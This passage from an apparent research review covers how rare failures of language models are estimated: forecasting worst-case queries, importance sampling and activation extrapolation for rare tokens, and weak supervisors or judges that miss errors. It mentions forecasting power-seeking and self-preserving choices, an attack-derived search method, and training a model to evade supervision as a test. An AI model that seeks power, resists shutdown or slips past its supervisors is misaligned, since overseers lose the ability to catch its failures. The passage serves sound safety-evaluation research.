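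When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sample sizes tested, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the highest, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were also too low, and so falsely reassuring about safety, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

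They also forecast whether instructions given to a model in advance, such as telling it to act as a health assistant, would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. The forecast probability was off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points when no instruction in the test sample had made the bad choice more likely than not. A developer would most need a forecast in those cases, because the test has not revealed a failure.

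These forecasts extend at most three powers of ten beyond the test, and they assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. An attacker who adapts to the model would break this assumption. Because each forecast is fitted to only ten points, it can also vary considerably between samples of queries.

For a weak-to-strong student on a yes-or-no task, the elicitation probability is the probability the student assigns to the wrong answer, which is easy to obtain if the experimenter knows which answer is wrong. A student with 90% accuracy already gets many test questions wrong, so counting every error as a failure would leave little to forecast. The experimenter would need to choose a narrower failure that does not occur in the test, such as approving a program that would wipe a hospital's records.

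A concentrated blind spot could make the method fail even with a perfect answer key, because the forecast treats the worst queries as more extreme versions of milder ones. Suppose a student always fails on one topic, and that topic makes up 1 query in 10,000. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of missing the topic. The ten highest scores would then come from other topics, and a line through them might not reveal that this one was different. If the weak supervisor decided which outputs counted as failures, the forecast could miss the blind spot even when the test included that topic.

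### Estimating the probability from the model itself

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked whether a model's internal activations could help estimate the probability of an output too rare to sample. They chose a problem small enough that the true probability was known. Their models had one, two or four layers, and the rare event was the model ranking a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. They used eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or pieces of Python code.

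To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. They then picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs. Ordinary sampling would usually not produce the chosen token even once in that many runs.

One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that trigger the output and then corrects for how much more common those inputs are in the search than in ordinary use. Suppose a search produces the rare output on 1 input in 10, and each of these inputs is 100,000 times more common in the search. The estimated probability in ordinary use is 1/10 × 1/100,000, or 1 in a million. Wu and Hilton tried two versions. One adjusted the probability of each input token separately, and the other took a random walk through possible inputs, using a technique adapted from an automated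 attack on chatbots. The random walk did better on the larger models, probably because their behaviour depends more on how tokens combine.

The correction works only if the search finds a triggering input, but the other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need one. Its main version records the model's activations on random inputs, just before the model chooses a token, and splits each set of activations into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This turns 65,536 real examples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare token.

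Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation in these experiments, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still see promise in activation extrapolation because searching for an input that causes a failure can be infeasible even when the failure's probability is easy to estimate. For example, a model might output a one-way hash of its input, like the scrambled passwords in section 6. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

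The comparison between the two approaches depends on how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. Their formula gives a penalty of about 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low, about 1.4 to one ten times too high, and an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero. To avoid infinite penalties, they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have.

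Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero and needs no such adjustment. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Activation extrapolation avoided this but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. It starts with a large set of simulated activations and keeps those that come closest to producing the target token. It then copies these, changes them slightly, and repeats the selection with a higher threshold until the activations produce the token. If a tenth are kept at each of six steps, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or 1 in a million.

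The best method depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, the new method did best on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted for much more, activation extrapolation did best because its errors were usually overestimates. A developer in a high-stakes setting might reasonably prefer it for the same reason.

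Even with 4.3 billion samples, the true probabilities were uncertain, because an output with a probability of 1 in a billion would appear only about four times, which gives a standard error of nearly 50%. The simulated activations may also not correspond to any real text. Parulekar and Liu say their method gives diagnostic evidence and does not certify that a model is safe. They haven't tested it on large models, natural prompts or long responses.

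Other recent work deals with whole responses. According to Parulekar and Liu, Angell and colleagues (2026) steer a model towards unsafe answers and then use importance sampling to estimate how often the original model would give a harmful response to the same query. This takes far fewer samples than repeatedly querying the original model. Jones and colleagues had suggested using importance sampling to make their own forecasts more efficient.

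### Deciding what counts as a failure

These methods all need a rule for deciding whether an output is a failure. Wu and Hilton suggest that another model could provide it. To estimate how often a model writes faulty code, for example, a developer could define a failure as any program in which GPT-4 reports a bug.

The judge would have to be more reliable than the student, because its mistakes could easily outnumber the failures. Suppose a student fails once in a million uses and the judge wrongly reports 1 in every 1,000 correct answers as a failure. In a million answers, the judge would report about 1,000 failures, and at most one would be real. A better estimation method would only measure the judge's errors more precisely. To avoid false alarms, Wu and Hilton define catastrophe so strictly that a model couldn't meet the definition by accident.

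Missed failures are the more serious problem for weak-to-strong students. A weak judge would accept the errors it can't recognise, so the estimated failure rate could be close to zero when the real one was high. A more capable judge might share the student's errors, as section 2 described. If developers had a judge they could trust on these inputs, they could use it to label the training data and would have less need for a weak supervisor.

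When failures are too rare to appear in a test set, developers can test the supervision itself. They train a model to produce a stand-in for the feared failure without the supervision catching it, and they choose a stand-in that they can check for by other means.

An experimenter could also generate inputs whose right answer is already known. Suppose a program generator inserts a security flaw into every program it writes, and the flaw is of a type that the weak supervisor can't recognise. Every program is then unsafe, so the student fails whenever it answers "safe", and nobody has to judge the answer. The failure is also a single token, the kind of output that Wu and Hilton's methods handle. If the student answered "safe" for 1 flawed program in 100,000, and 1 program in 50 had such a flaw in ordinary use, the student would wrongly approve about 1 program in 5 million. Comparing this with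 the same estimate for the strong ceiling would show how much of the risk came from the weak labels.

None of the four papers tests a weak-to-strong student, and this experiment would require some new work. Wu and Hilton's inputs are strings of independently chosen tokens, not working programs, although they suggest that a separate model could generate more realistic ones. A student large enough to be interesting would have far more than four layers. The estimate would also cover only flaws that somebody knows how to insert, and the student might handle those better than flaws nobody has thought of.
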